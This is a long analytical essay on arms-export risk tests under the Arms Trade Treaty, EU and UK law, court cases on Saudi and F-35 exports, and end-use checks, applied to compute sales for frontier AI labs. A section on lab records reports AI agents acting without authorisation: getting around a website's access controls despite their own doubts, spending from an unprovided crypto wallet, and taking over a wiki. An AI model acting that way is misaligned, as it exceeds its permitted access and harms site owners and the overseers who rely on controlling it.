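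Governments and lawyers disagree about what counts as knowledge. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that a state must actually know that the crimes would follow, and that a clear risk that they might follow is a much lower threshold (Lammy, 2025). The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq takes the broader view that a state can break the rule if it should have known of the risk. Males and Steyn (2025) set out both positions in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* without choosing between them.

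The British reading fits the wording better, because Article 6 concerns what a buyer "would" do with the arms and Article 7 concerns what it "could" do. If a risk were enough to trigger the ban, Article 7 would be nearly redundant. But the British reading also makes the ban very narrow, because nobody can be certain how an army will use shells it has not yet received. It also gives governments a reason not to investigate their customers, since the ban applies only if they have actual knowledge.

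### Weighing the sales that remain

If Article 6 does not forbid the sale, the officer turns to Article 7, which applies only to exports and has four steps:

1. Would the arms contribute to peace and security, or undermine them?
2. Could somebody use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of human rights or of international humanitarian law (the laws of war), or an act of terrorism or organised crime?
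3. Could the exporting or importing state do anything to reduce these risks?
4. Is there still an "overriding" risk of any of these harms? If so, the state must refuse.

At the first step, the particular weapons on order have to help the buyer defend itself, and a need for defence is not enough, according to Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues (2016) in *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*. Artillery shells would help to stop an invading army, but riot guns would not. At the second step, even a single serious violation counts.

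Possible precautions at the third step include an end-use certificate, inspections after delivery, more secure storage and training in the laws of war. But training may take years to change how an army's gunners behave, and the army can fire the shells in the week they arrive. Casey-Maslen and colleagues therefore advise officials to be cautious about how much weight they give such measures.

States made these articles flexible on purpose. In *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, Beijer (2021) explains that importing states did not want foreigners to second-guess their choice of weapons, while some exporters wanted the freedom to put alliances and foreign policy first. Neither group wanted an international body to interpret the treaty. Each state therefore judges its own sales, and many large exporters have not joined. Between 2016 and 2020, eight countries outside the treaty, including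 the United States and Russia, accounted for 62% of the world's exports of major arms.

### What makes a risk "overriding"

Most hard cases depend on the fourth step, and states never agreed on what "overriding" means. Under a 2011 draft, states would have had to refuse a sale if there was a "substantial" risk of harm. By July 2012, "overriding" had replaced "substantial". At least one influential state wanted to be able to arm regimes under pressure, and sometimes rebels, despite a risk of misuse. Other states kept trying to change the word until the last conference, without success.

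The British government takes "overriding" to mean greater than the benefits, so the officer weighs the danger to civilians against what the shells would do for peace and security. Amnesty International also accepts some weighing, but holds that the exporter must show that the sale would do good and that the likely harm would not outweigh that good.

On another reading, a risk is overriding if precautions cannot reduce it to an acceptable level. This test is incomplete without a definition of "acceptable". Switzerland and Liechtenstein supplied one by declaring that a state must refuse an export if the harm is more likely than not even after precautions. New Zealand set a stricter standard by treating "overriding" as if the treaty still said "substantial", which is close to the EU and UK test of clear risk.

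Suppose the officer estimates a 30% chance that the army will use the shells in a serious violation, even with every available precaution. On the British reading, the officer may approve the sale if the shells are important enough to the country's defence. The Swiss declaration would not require a refusal either, because 30% is less than half. New Zealand would probably have to refuse, however badly the buyer needed the shells, because a 30% chance of a war crime is surely substantial.

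The legal argument for the British reading is stronger. In ordinary English, an overriding consideration is one that matters more than the others, and it would be odd to make officials ask whether a sale helps peace and security if the answer could never count in its favour. Casey-Maslen and colleagues also think weighing is the more natural reading, though they accept that New Zealand's view could prevail if enough states adopted it.

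The balancing test is less good at protecting civilians. "Peace and security" is vague enough to cover almost any sale to an ally, and the government that wants to make the sale does the weighing. Andrew Clapham, who co-wrote the commentary, warns that such reasoning comes close to letting the end justify the means, which human rights law exists to prevent. Fixed thresholds are harder to manipulate, but they can ignore the severity of a violation. The Swiss threshold measures only likelihood, so a 30% chance of a massacre is treated the same as a 30% chance of one unlawful shot. That would be a serious problem in judging unlikely catastrophes, including those people fear from AI.

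### Clear risk in Europe and Britain

The EU's Common Position, which sets binding rules on arms exports for member states, avoids some of this uncertainty. A state must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of the laws of war. The EU revised the Common Position in 2025, but the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) still applied the clear risk test that October. The UK's 2021 Strategic Export Licensing Criteria use almost the same words. Both sets of rules also apply the test to internal repression, such as torture.

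"Clear" means that the officer needs good evidence that the danger is real, and "might" means that the officer does not have to show that harm will probably follow. If the 30% estimate for the shells is based on solid evidence of how the army has behaved, the risk is probably clear, and the officer should refuse.

| Test | When a state must refuse | Whether benefits can justify the sale |
|---|---|---|
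| ATT Article 6 | It knows that the arms would serve to commit listed atrocities | No |
| ATT Article 7 | An overriding risk remains after precautions | Yes on the British reading, no on New Zealand's |
| EU Common Position | There is a clear risk of serious violations | No |
| UK criteria | There is a clear risk of serious violations | No, unless ministers make an exception |

The exception in the last row comes from a sentence at the end of the UK criteria, under which the criteria apply "without prejudice" to specific measures that ministers may announce to Parliament. This sentence attracted little attention until ministers used it for parts of the F-35 fighter jet.

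### British arms for Saudi Arabia

The longest test of the clear-risk rule in the English courts arose from the war in Yemen. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) argued that Britain should stop licensing arms for Saudi Arabia, which was leading the bombing. The High Court had to decide whether ministers could lawfully conclude that there was no clear risk. CAAT relied on reports from UN experts and human rights groups that air strikes had repeatedly hit civilians. The government replied that it knew more than those experts and groups, partly through its military contacts with the Saudis. The judges heard some of the government's evidence in secret, and in July 2017 they ruled in its favour.

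CAAT won on one ground in the Court of Appeal in June 2019. The court held that ministers had acted irrationally by not trying to work out whether past air strikes had broken the laws of war, because a buyer's record is an obvious guide to what it may do next. Officials had to make the attempt even though they might not be able to reach a view on every strike.

The court told ministers to take the decision again, but did not itself find that there was a clear risk. Ministers promised not to approve new arms for use in Yemen in the meantime. In July 2020 they said they had found some possible violations, but that these were "isolated incidents" that happened at different times and for different reasons. They then resumed licensing. The High Court rejected CAAT's second challenge in June 2023.

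The ministers' explanation was weak, because a generally careless air force would also hit civilians at different times and for different reasons. But the judges were asking whether a reasonable minister could have reached the decision in that way, not whether ministers had judged the risk correctly. Males and Steyn quote the 2019 judgment, in which the court called this "a deliberately high threshold" and said that a court may not step in merely because it would have preferred a different process.

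### F-35 parts in the Netherlands

The Dutch case concerned parts for the F-35, which the United States builds with seven partner countries and sells to others, including Israel. A warehouse in the Netherlands supplies spare parts to several countries that fly the F-35. In 2016 the Dutch government issued a licence with no end date, so the warehouse could send parts to Israel without asking permission each time. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel began its campaign in Gaza, the minister responsible reviewed the licence and left it in place.

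Three Dutch organisations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, asked a court to stop the deliveries, but lost in December 2023. In February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s in serious violations of the laws of war, and ordered the Dutch government to stop the exports within seven days. The government complied but appealed the ruling.

In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court overturned the order, though it gave the campaigners much of what they wanted. It made three main points, which Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders (2025), in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, explain:

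- The treaty and the Common Position encourage a state to review a licence when new information appears, but do not oblige it to.
- A minister who does carry out a review has to apply the clear-risk test, and must stop the exports if there is a clear risk. No other consideration can save them.
- The minister, and not the court, has to judge whether the risk is clear. The appeal court should have sent the decision back instead of making it.

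The court gave the minister six weeks to review the licence again and kept the ban in force in the meantime. The government then decided to keep the ban. No Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since February 12, 2024, according to *Crucial victory*, an account by PAX, one of the organisations that brought the case.

The court's first point could discourage ministers from reviewing old licences, because a review may force them to cancel a licence they could otherwise leave in place. The court's independent adviser had recommended the opposite rule, that a state must review a licence when it learns of a clear risk. This seems better, especially for licences that never expire, because a rule against selling in the face of a clear risk achieves little if the government has to check only on the day it issues the licence.

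### F-35 parts in Britain

Britain makes more F-35 parts than any country except the United States, and is the only source of some parts the aircraft needs to fly. In the summer of 2024, British officials concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war in Gaza. They were most concerned about the treatment of detainees and the war's effect on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation. The foreign secretary advised that there was a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in serious violations of those laws, and called this "the only conclusion available to him". On September 2 the government suspended about 30 of some 350 licences.

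The British government made an exception for the F-35. Britain would no longer send parts directly to Israel, but it would go on supplying the assembly lines and the shared pool of spares, from which Israel also draws. Ministers said that Britain could not keep its parts out of Israeli aircraft without the other partners' agreement, which it had no realistic chance of getting. The only way to be sure was to stop supplying everyone, which the defence secretary warned would weaken NATO and have a "profound impact on international peace and security".

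Al-Haq asked the High Court to declare the exception unlawful. Since the government had already found a clear risk, the argument was about whether ministers could allow the exports anyway. In June 2025 Males and Steyn decided, for three reasons, that the court could not stop the exports. First, the government's decision concerned national defence and relations with allies, which are matters for ministers who answer to Parliament. Second, the government had not misapplied its criteria, because it had openly set them aside. Third, a court could ask only whether the government's reading of the treaties was "tenable", and the judges thought it was.

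One of Al-Haq's arguments was that ministers had studied in detail what would happen if Britain stopped supplying the programme, but had not estimated how likely Israel was to commit serious violations with the aircraft, or how grave those would be. They had found only that there was a clear risk. The judges agreed that even the secret evidence contained no such estimate. They still thought the decision was rational, because ministers believed the danger of stopping supply was so much greater that no estimate would have changed their minds.

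This is enough to show that the ministers were not irrational, which was the question before the court. But it is a poor way to weigh two dangers, because anyone who judges one to be greater should have some idea of how great the other is, especially when civilian lives are at stake. Ministers may have been right about NATO, but nobody outside the government can tell how much harm in Gaza they would have accepted to protect it.

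Al-Haq sought permission to appeal. According to the summary of *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), three Court of Appeal judges refused it on November 12, mainly because ministers had not claimed to be applying the criteria when they made the exception.

The government has since tightened its policy but kept the exception. By late September 2026 it had suspended or refused more than 80 licences, according to *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel* (Eichner, 2026). Officials now also consider each application in light of Britain's view that Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory is unlawful. Emily Thornberry, who chairs Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, suggested that Britain follow the Dutch and mark its parts as not intended for Israeli aircraft.

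Although their court cases differed, both countries have stopped sending F-35 parts directly to Israel and have kept supplying the wider programme. Dutch campaigners also tried to block parts that reach Israel through the United States, but Males and Steyn noted in June 2025 that a Dutch court had refused to restrict them and that a further challenge was pending. The clear-risk test works well when a part has one destination, but badly when a country sends parts to a common stock and cannot tell which of them a particular customer will receive.

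### Whether the tests restrain anyone

Anna Stavrianakis, an international relations scholar at the University of Sussex, argues that risk assessment mainly serves to make arms sales look legitimate. When critics ask whether a sale will kill civilians, ministers describe how carefully they considered it. *UK arms export licensing system*, published by Campaign Against Arms Trade, asks whether British controls are "broken beyond repair or ineffective by design" and calls for a complete two-way arms embargo on Israel.

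Much of what happened in these cases supports them. CAAT won in 2019, but a year later ministers resumed approving arms for Saudi Arabia after a better-documented assessment. In the F-35 case, the risk was too clear to deny, so ministers made an exception. The Italian court that examined bomb exports to Saudi Arabia found that officials had violated the Arms Trade Treaty, but nobody was convicted.

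British officials have also shown little interest in finding out how Israel uses its F-35s. The Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a July 2026 hearing at which a defence ministry official told MPs that the ministry did not monitor Israeli aircraft movements. He said it had no evidence of how Israel used F-35s in Gaza apart from occasional newspaper reports. Earlier in the hearing, committee member Charlie Maynard had cited a statement by Israel's ambassador to Washington that Israeli pilots had flown the aircraft for more hours than the pilots of all the other foreign partners. Maynard accused the government of "pleading ignorance". If Article 6 requires actual knowledge, not knowing how the aircraft are used helps the government legally.

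The best reply to Stavrianakis is that courts and critics can enforce the tests. Without the clear-risk rule, the Dutch organisations would have had no case, and the warehouse would probably still be sending parts to Israel. In Britain, ministers suspended about 30 licences in September 2024. Al-Haq had already challenged the government's earlier refusal to suspend licences, and a hearing was due that October. The lawsuit may not have caused the suspension, but the rule required officials to assess Israel's conduct. Once they had done so honestly, ministers had to act on the result or publicly explain why they would not. Much of the government's reasoning is now public because of the court case.

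Stavrianakis is right that a careful process can make a bad sale look respectable, and the Saudi decision of 2020 is a good example. That does not mean the process never stops a sale. The tests seem to restrain governments most when they have little to lose by refusing, as with direct deliveries to Israel, and least when an important alliance or defence programme is at stake.

An embargo would be harder to evade, because officials would not have to judge any risks, but it would also block equipment that protects civilians. Some of Britain's remaining licences for the Israeli government cover missile defence, which Israel needs against rockets from Gaza and missiles from Iran. A supporter of an embargo could answer that losing those parts too would put more pressure on Israel to change its conduct, but civilians would be less protected from these attacks.

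Parliament could take the smaller step of writing the clear-risk test into binding law, as the Netherlands has done, and giving ministers no power to set it aside. Parliament would have to specify whether the test covers parts that go into a shared pool. If such a law had covered those parts in 2024, ministers could not have kept supplying the F-35 programme unless they found that the risk was not clear. The foreign secretary had told them that the risk was clear.

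## Applying the risk tests to unlikely catastrophes

Governments designed the risk tests in arms export law for harms that are fairly likely and well documented, such as air strikes on civilians by an air force that has carried them out before. A company selling compute to a frontier lab has to judge an unlikely, unprecedented danger that could kill far more people than any air strike. Export law doesn't cover a domestic sale, but the company can apply the same reasoning if it first decides what counts as a "clear risk".

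### Three readings of "clear risk"

A risk might be clear because the harm is likely, which is roughly the Swiss view of the ATT.

A risk might also be clear because the evidence for it is good, even if the harm will probably not happen. This reading fits the EU's rules best. The Council of the EU tells licensing officers in its guidance to look at the buyer's history, its present conduct and any coming event, such as an election, that could lead to repression. Casey-Maslen and colleagues describe a similar United Nations rule for peacekeeping missions. A mission may not support local forces if it has "substantial grounds" for believing there is a real risk of grave violations and the authorities do nothing about it, even if withholding support makes the mission's own work harder. Good evidence cannot be enough by itself, though, because officials have excellent evidence that a soldier could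 misuse almost any weapon.

A risk might also be clear because the expected harm is large. Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would harm, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can count for more than a large chance of a lesser one. Amnesty International's reading of the ATT comes closest to this, since its test is whether the possible harm is "so grave and likely" that it overrides the good the weapons would do.

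In most arms cases, how officials interpret the risk test hardly matters. When an air force regularly bombs markets, for example, the probability of harm is high, the evidence is good, and many deaths are expected.

### Two invented sales

Compute can separate the three readings, as an invented example shows. An arms shipment has a 60% chance of contributing to 100 wrongful deaths. A compute contract raises the chance of an event that kills 10 million people by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The expected deaths are

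arms: 0.6 × 100 = 60

compute: 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000.

| Reading of "clear risk" | Arms shipment | Compute contract |
|---|---|---|
| High probability (refuse above 50%) | Refuse | Approve |
| Good evidence | Refuse if the army's record supports the 60% | Depends on the evidence about the lab |
| Large expected harm | 60 deaths | 1,000 deaths, so the worse of the two |

A probability threshold blocks the shipment and allows the contract, although the contract has nearly seventeen times as many expected deaths. The result also depends on how a supplier divides up its business. Five hundred contracts like this one would together add about five percentage points to the chance of the disaster, yet an official examining them one at a time would approve them all. An expected-harm test doesn't have this flaw, because the expected deaths from each contract are added together.

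The 0.01 points could come from assuming a 1% chance that frontier AI will cause such an event in the next few years, and that this contract supplies 1% of the compute for frontier training. If danger rises in proportion to compute, the contract's share is 1% of 1%. That assumption is crude, because a reckless lab may add far more danger per unit of compute than a careful one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026, gives some support for the first 1%. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if it progressed rapidly, and a 0.08% chance if it progressed slowly. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 10 million must be at least as high. Using the slow-progress figure reduces the contract's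 expected deaths from 1,000 to 80, which is still more than the arms shipment's 60.

### How much risk each person bears

Many philosophers prefer to judge a risk by what each person exposed to it could reasonably complain about, rather than by adding up deaths across the world. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that chance is no longer a violation. If any chance at all were a violation, even driving to work would violate other people's rights.

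This approach favours the compute contract over the arms shipment. If the shipment threatens a town of 10,000 people, each of them has about a one in 170 chance of dying. The contract threatens everyone on Earth, but each person's chance of dying from it is only about one in 8 million, so the townspeople have a far stronger complaint.

A factory whose fumes gave every person on Earth a one in 8 million chance of a fatal cancer would almost certainly kill about 1,000 people. Each person would face little danger, but few people would think it acceptable for the owners to run the factory purely for their own profit.

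The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another but meet this condition because nearly everyone gains from having roads, while the factory fails it because its victims get nothing. A frontier lab could meet it if the people it endangered received a fair share of the benefits. This is plausible for a patient whose doctor uses the lab's model, but less so for a farmer who will never encounter it.

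### The contract under the treaty's steps

The ATT's assessment begins with the benefits. Casey-Maslen and colleagues observe that the test for benefits is whether weapons "would" contribute to peace and security, while the test for misuse is only whether somebody "could" misuse them. They take "would" to require a high probability, so an official should be harder to convince of a benefit than of a danger. They also think a small shipment is difficult to justify as a contribution to peace, because it changes little.

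A lab could object that if small chances of enormous harm count, small chances of enormous benefits should count too. The lab would be right, but the supplier has to treat both the same way. It cannot dismiss the danger because its contract provides only 1% of the compute, then take full credit for a benefit such as a cure for cancer. Suppose frontier models will speed up drug research enough to save 100,000 lives. The contract's share is 1,000 lives, which equals the number of expected deaths.

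*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of how much precautions could reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. Such harm included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In late 2025 the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 12% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. With such efforts, the estimate for AI systems pursuing the wrong goals fell by eight points, to 9%. If precautions reduced the contract's danger by a similar proportion, the expected deaths would fall to about 550.

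A supplier should give the lab credit only for precautions that already work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. They found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies mostly described open research questions. A plan to solve such a problem later should not count as a precaution, just as an arms exporter should not count training in the laws of war that the buyer's gunners have not yet taken.

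The last step is to judge the risk that remains. On the British reading of the ATT, the contract passes because the 1,000 lives saved outweigh the 550 lost. It passes the Swiss test even without precautions. New Zealand refuses exports with a "substantial" risk, so whether the contract passes there depends on whether that word refers to the probability of harm, which is tiny here, or to the scale of the harm, which is 550 deaths.

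The British result is less secure than it looks because the lab probably supplied the estimate for drug research, and the people who would die have not agreed to the exchange. A refusal or delay might also lose only part of the benefit. If the lab trained the same model a year later with better safeguards, most of the 1,000 patients would still live, but anyone who argues for delay has to count those who would die waiting.

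Even if 550 is the right number, the supplier doesn't bear all the responsibility for it. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and governments, and comparatively little to companies that provide computing infrastructure. The study defined responsibility partly as having the skills and resources to deal with a risk. A chip company has few of these, so it makes more sense for it to ask the lab for evidence of safety than to do the safety research itself.

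### Tiny probabilities and unreliable numbers

A well-known weakness of expected harm is that a very unlikely outcome can dominate the calculation if the claimed stakes are large enough. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger raises the reward until even a tiny chance of it is worth more than the wallet. A campaigner could similarly block any sale by naming a large enough number of deaths.

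One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as if it could not happen. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the next day and does not worry about it. The invented contract falls exactly on Buffon's threshold. If the contract were 1% smaller, it would fall below the threshold and the supplier could ignore the danger, which seems arbitrary.

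It is better to ask why the probability is small. The mugger's promise is improbable because nothing supports it, while the contract's danger is small because the contract is a small part of a large industry whose overall danger many experts take seriously. A supplier can dismiss a disaster that somebody has merely imagined, but it should count its share of the risk when there is good evidence for one. This combines the second and third readings of "clear risk" by using evidence to decide whether a danger counts and expected harm to decide how much.

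A sceptic could object that the evidence consists of experts' guesses, which do differ. In an older Forecasting Research Institute project, participants worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while sceptical participants gave 0.12%. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and do not measure how often such events occur. They also mention forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though these forecasts are for a disaster that kills hundreds of millions. At a probability of 0.01%, the invented contract would cause only 10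 expected deaths, fewer than the arms shipment.

So the numbers cannot settle a close case. They can still help if the supplier works backwards. The contract and the arms shipment have equal expected deaths when the contract adds

60 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0006 percentage points,

or about one in 170,000. A supplier that considers the contract less dangerous than the shipment has to believe that the added chance is smaller than this. It may have good reasons, but "nobody knows" isn't one of them, since someone who has no idea of the probability cannot be confident that it is below one in 170,000. Licensing officers also have to guess. The 60% for the arms shipment would be somebody's judgement about an army.

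Some AI disasters are likely enough to concern even an official who cares only about probability. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That estimate covers the whole industry over more than two decades, so it does not make any one contract likely to cause harm. But a supplier can still have reasons to check its customers, even if it doesn't believe AI will end the world.

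In a shortage, refusing the contract may also make things worse. If the chips go to another lab that would add 0.02 points to the chance of disaster, expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 2,000. If the other lab would add only 0.002 points, they fall to 200. A supplier can compare labs because they do differ in how careful they are, at least on paper. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The risk that a worse lab will get the chips cannot justify every sale, since every lab can claim that its rivals are worse. Several of the policies measure risk relative to competitors, which would let all the labs become less careful together.

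### What could replace a human rights record

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests judging an arms buyer's military record by asking whether the buyer has committed serious violations, whether it punished those responsible, and whether it keeps strict control over its weapons. The Council of the EU also asks whether the buyer has accepted outside monitoring and acted on the findings. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent is its record of smaller failures.

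Forlini (2026) describes one such record in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents acting without authorisation. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but it carried on. In another, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

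These incidents are weak evidence about the worst outcomes. An army that has shelled one village might well shell another, but taking money from a wallet is very different from killing 10 million people. A supplier can learn more from the lab's response. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose them. It found the June 26 wallet incident in September. A lab that takes that long to notice a small theft might not notice something worse in time to stop it. The ICRC's question about strict control therefore applies to labs even better than its question about past violations.

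In its favour, OpenAI also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, tightened its security and extended its monitoring. A supplier could later ask whether similar incidents have stopped. The Council of the EU warns officers that a long time without publicised abuses does not prove that a buyer has reformed. A few months without reported incidents at a lab are even weaker evidence, because the lab may not have looked for them.

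It would be a mistake for suppliers to judge labs by counting incidents, because the labs that look hardest for incidents and publish the most would appear worst. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, collects 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This does not show that Anthropic's models behave seven times as badly as OpenAI's. If suppliers held such counts against a lab, the lab would have a reason to publish less.

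Labs can already keep incidents quiet. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, and confirmed the incident only after Reuters exposed it. The European rules that OpenAI has accepted might not have required a report. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, they set deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki takeover is not clearly either. UN investigators can interview an army's victims, but often only the lab knows what its agents did. A supplier could therefore ask whether the lab keeps the records that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping for investigators, including logs of each agent's actions and details of the tools it used.

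Evaluation results are better evidence about the future, because a lab can test for a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to do harm. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI already uses evaluations and incident investigations to estimate the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A supplier could ask to see these estimates, though it should trust them less if no outsider has checked them. The supplier also has to decide on a contract before the lab trains the new model, so the evaluation results will usually describe an older, weaker one.

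A good estimate of risk is of little use unless the lab has decided how much risk is too much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but this definition doesn't state what probability of such harm the company would accept. Every company that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk, and many used words such as "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Written promises are also imperfect evidence of what companies do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and some companies have weakened their policies without explaining why.

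A supplier could still learn a good deal by asking every lab the same questions: what chance of disaster it would accept, how its latest model performed in tests, and how long it took to discover its last few incidents. The answers would help the supplier tell whether the next lab in the queue is more careful than the one it is thinking of refusing, although they would not produce a reliable probability of catastrophe.

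## End-use certificates and how use is checked

A customer's answers are of little use if nobody can check them. In the arms trade, the buyer gives the most important answers in an end-use certificate, and the exporting government sometimes sends inspectors to check whether they are still true.

### What the buyer signs

A certificate for 500 anti-tank missiles would typically state:

- who is selling the missiles, who is buying them and who will finally hold them
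- the model and the number
- what the end user wants them for, often in terms as broad as national defence
- that the buyer will not sell, lend or give them to anyone else without the exporting government's consent
- in stricter versions, that the exporting government may inspect them after delivery

An official with the authority to commit the end user, usually someone in the defence ministry, signs the end-use certificate. For sensitive exports, the United States uses a form that both the importer and the end user sign. American officials can ask the foreign government to sign it too.

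If a state breaks its promise, the exporter can't easily take it to court, but the exporting government can refuse the next licence, hold back deliveries or stop selling to that buyer. These penalties matter a great deal to an army that needs more missiles, but have little effect on one that already has enough. Private brokers and importers are easier to punish, because a prosecutor can charge them with lying to obtain a licence.

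### Checks after delivery

Switzerland began inspecting exported weapons, and asking buyers to accept the inspections, after a Swiss hand grenade appeared in a 2012 photograph from the Syrian civil war. A Swiss company had sold the grenades to the United Arab Emirates, which promised not to pass them on but gave some to Jordan. From there they reached Syria. Germany adopted a similar policy in 2015 and carried out its first inspection in 2017.

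The United States has two programmes for checking how exported weapons are used. Blue Lantern, run by the State Department, covers weapons that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers. Officials may check a buyer before approving the licence, before the goods leave or after they arrive. Golden Sentry, run by the Defense Department, covers weapons that the US government transfers. American officers stationed in the buyer's country inspect the most sensitive items, such as night-vision devices, and the programme uses seals, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors.

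In fiscal 2022, Blue Lantern officials began 305 checks in more than 60 countries, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. They closed 226 and judged 67 of those, or 30%, unfavourable. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg put the unfavourable share at more than a third in fiscal 2024 and less than a third in fiscal 2025.

Officials choose to check sales that already look risky, and they count a case as unfavourable if the foreign company doesn't reply or its details don't match the licence application. These figures therefore don't show that a third of American weapons go astray, and they are weak evidence about the many thousands of sales that officials never checked.

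Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. GAO found that in February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have violated the terms of American transfers. The State Department investigates such incidents, and must tell Congress about any unauthorised transfer and any other substantial violation that may have occurred. It had reported three violations since 2019, and GAO found that the department could not show whether it had considered reporting most of the other incidents. It also hadn't shared its findings with American officers abroad, who could have used them to try to prevent a repeat. Those officers had no clear rules about which incidents to report. They told the auditors that they used "professional judgment", according to The Intercept (2025).

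More staff and money can improve weapons tracking, even in a war. The Pentagon's watchdog at first criticised how the United States tracked sensitive weapons in Ukraine. The United States then hired more people and expanded its inspections, and later reviews found a marked improvement.

### Why certificates fail

End-use certificates can be forged, and a licensing officer may not know what another country's real certificates look like or who should sign them. The officer can catch many forgeries by calling that country's defence ministry, using a phone number from a source other than the certificate.

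Calling the buyer's defence ministry to verify a certificate doesn't help if the ministry is part of the scheme. In 1999, 68 tonnes of weapons went from Ukraine to Burkina Faso with a certificate from Burkina Faso's defence ministry saying the weapons were for its own use. A UN panel found that they soon went on to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo. A buyer may also sign in good faith and decide years later to pass the weapons on to an ally that asks for help.

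Inspections can expose these kinds of diversion, but they are much less useful against misuse by the authorised buyer. An inspector who counts the missiles in a bunker can tell that one is gone, but has to rely on the army's account of where it landed. Exporting governments don't always ask for such an account. Britain, for example, did not monitor the movements of Israel's F-35s.

### What BIS asks of chip sellers

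Chip exporters do much of this checking themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists eleven red flags in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on May 13, 2025, and two of them concern timing. The United States first restricted these chips in October 2022, so BIS is suspicious of a customer that bought none before then, or that has bought far more since. A new customer may be a front that smugglers created to get around the restrictions, or it may simply be a new company.

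Other red flags suggest that the customer isn't a real user of the chips. For example, its address may be a private home or a lawyer's office, it may have almost no presence online, or it may refuse to say where its parent company is based. A data centre may be unable to show that it has enough power and cooling for the servers it has ordered. A cloud provider may be unable to confirm that all its users are headquartered outside China. BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts available for such servers, enough to run several thousand advanced chips.

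BIS forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for. Under US export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. This is a better rule than the British reading of Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, because it doesn't reward ignorance.

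BIS also advises sellers to obtain an end-user certification, which resembles an arms certificate but usually comes from a company instead of a ministry. The customer states its line of business, where it will install the chips, and whether it will use them, resell them or rent them out. It promises to obey US export rules and to require its own customers to do the same. A cloud provider also attests that it is not giving companies from China or other embargoed countries access to the chips for training AI models. BIS suggests that suppliers visit the data centre or send an independent auditor to confirm the customer's statements.

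All this is advice, and companies may keep their own forms. But a seller that ignores a red flag may later be held to have had "knowledge" of a violation. The penalties can be large. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts the 2025 total, civil and criminal, at about $324 million.

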